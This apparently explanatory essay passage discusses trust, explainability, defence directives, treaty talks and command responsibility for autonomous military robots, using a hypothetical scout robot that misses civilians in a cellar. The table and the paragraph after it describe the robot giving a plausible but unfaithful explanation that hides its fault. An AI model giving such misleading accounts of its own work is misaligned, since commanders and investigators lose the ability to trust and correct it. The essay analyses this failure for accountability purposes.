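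One of their examples does connect trust to performance. French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those it had packed, which helped to restore confidence. This gave the supervisor a strong reason to check the machine and let the soldiers see a random sample of its work. But a parachute has only one job, whereas a scout robot may succeed in 50 ordinary houses and fail in the first one with a cellar, even if its designer is willing to risk their own safety on it.

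Balis and O'Neill wrote to help armed forces adopt AI for command, building on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a company that sells defence technology. They say their paper is not directly concerned with legal or ethical questions, which limits what their argument can prove. Even if human control fails to make people trust AI, it may still be worth requiring because it can prevent some deaths.

### What the rules ask for

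The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, addresses commanders most directly. The 2023 edition, as Wood quotes it, calls for personnel "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", of how it was developed and of how to use it in operations. Because this requirement applies to people, training could meet it without the machine explaining any particular decision. Wood notes that the directive doesn't specify how personnel should gain this understanding. The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation, since a technician and a captain need to understand different things. An officer would need to check for later amendments before relying on the 2023 wording.

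More general policies do mention explanation. Hepworth and colleagues list the European Union, South Korea, Australia, Britain and the United States among those with policies on responsible AI, which generally call for systems that are ethical, equitable, traceable, explainable and governable. Traceability helps an investigator reconstruct what happened. "Explainable" is harder to apply, because a corporal may not understand a system that an engineer can explain. These general terms don't establish what a specific document, such as Britain's JSP 936 or NATO's principles of responsible use, requires of a manufacturer, an operator or a commander. Anyone applying those documents would have to find out who must be able to understand the system.

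Existing treaty law places a different duty on states. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state could hardly do this for an autonomous weapon without good evidence of how the weapon behaves. But the article doesn't entitle the soldier who receives the weapon to an explanation.

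No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words.

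States agreed that a group of government experts will develop an instrument within two years. A News reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The agreement therefore doesn't yet require anything new of commanders or manufacturers. In 2025 the group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Hepworth and colleagues treat as a move away from meaningful human control. If the instrument keeps that phrase, states will still have to decide whether a person can exercise judgement over a machine that provides no explanation for its actions.

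### What the commander knew or should have known

Under international criminal law, a court can hold a commander responsible for crimes committed by his forces if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Ignorance is not always a defence, because the court can ask what a competent officer in the same position would have found out.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits robots awkwardly because it concerns crimes by people under a commander's authority, and a robot can't commit a crime. Even a terrible mistake isn't automatically a crime. If a machine caused unlawful harm, investigators would probably look first at people's own decisions, such as the order to use it there. But they would still ask what the commander knew and could have learned, whether in court or in the army's own inquiry.

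Suppose the scout robot labels a building as an enemy firing position with no civilians inside. The captain orders mortar fire, and a family sheltering in the cellar dies. The table shows how the information he received could affect his decision and a later inquiry.

| What the captain received | Help with the decision | Likely effect on a later inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| "No civilians detected, cellar not searched", with time to ask questions | He can hold fire until someone checks | He can't claim that he was unaware of the gap |
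| The same words deep in a long log, one minute before firing | Almost none | He had the information on paper and must show that he had no real chance to read it |
| A plausible but unfaithful list: no heat, no voices, no movement | It makes him surer of a wrong report | His mistake looks more reasonable |
| The verdict alone | None | Much depends on what tests and earlier failures should have told him |

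In the second case, the explanation mostly protects whoever sent it. A manufacturer or a headquarters can say that the warning was in the log, and the captain then has to explain why he didn't act on it. A fair inquiry would consider how much time he had, but he may not want to count on that. An army that sends commanders every available detail can therefore make them answerable for more without helping them decide.

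The unfaithful list is worse for everyone except the captain. It may persuade investigators that he acted sensibly, and perhaps he did. But if they stop there, nobody learns that the robot ignores cellars, and the next company will receive the same list. To find the fault, investigators would need to compare the list with the robot's log and then question the people who designed and approved the display. The list shouldn't protect the captain if he already had reason to question it, for example if the corporal had told him the week before that the robot never looks below ground level.

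A commander can learn from tests and past failures how a machine is likely to fail, without any explanation of its reasoning. Once the company's own reports have recorded three cellars that the machine missed, he would find it hard to argue that the fourth miss was unforeseeable. Some officers might therefore avoid reading such reports, but they would gain less by doing so under a standard that covers what they should have known.

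Wood places much of the responsibility on the handler, who knows the machine best and has the duty to halt an unlawful strike. This is clear, but it could let a captain blame a corporal for a mission he planned and a robot she didn't choose. Hepworth and colleagues ground accountability in the whole unit's system of controls, which better reflects how many people contribute to a decision, but an inquiry would still have to establish which of them could have prevented the deaths. It might be the corporal, if she saw that the search had left out the cellar and said nothing. It might also be the captain, if he knew that the testers had tried only 20 buildings with cellars and ordered the mortars to fire without asking whether this building had one.
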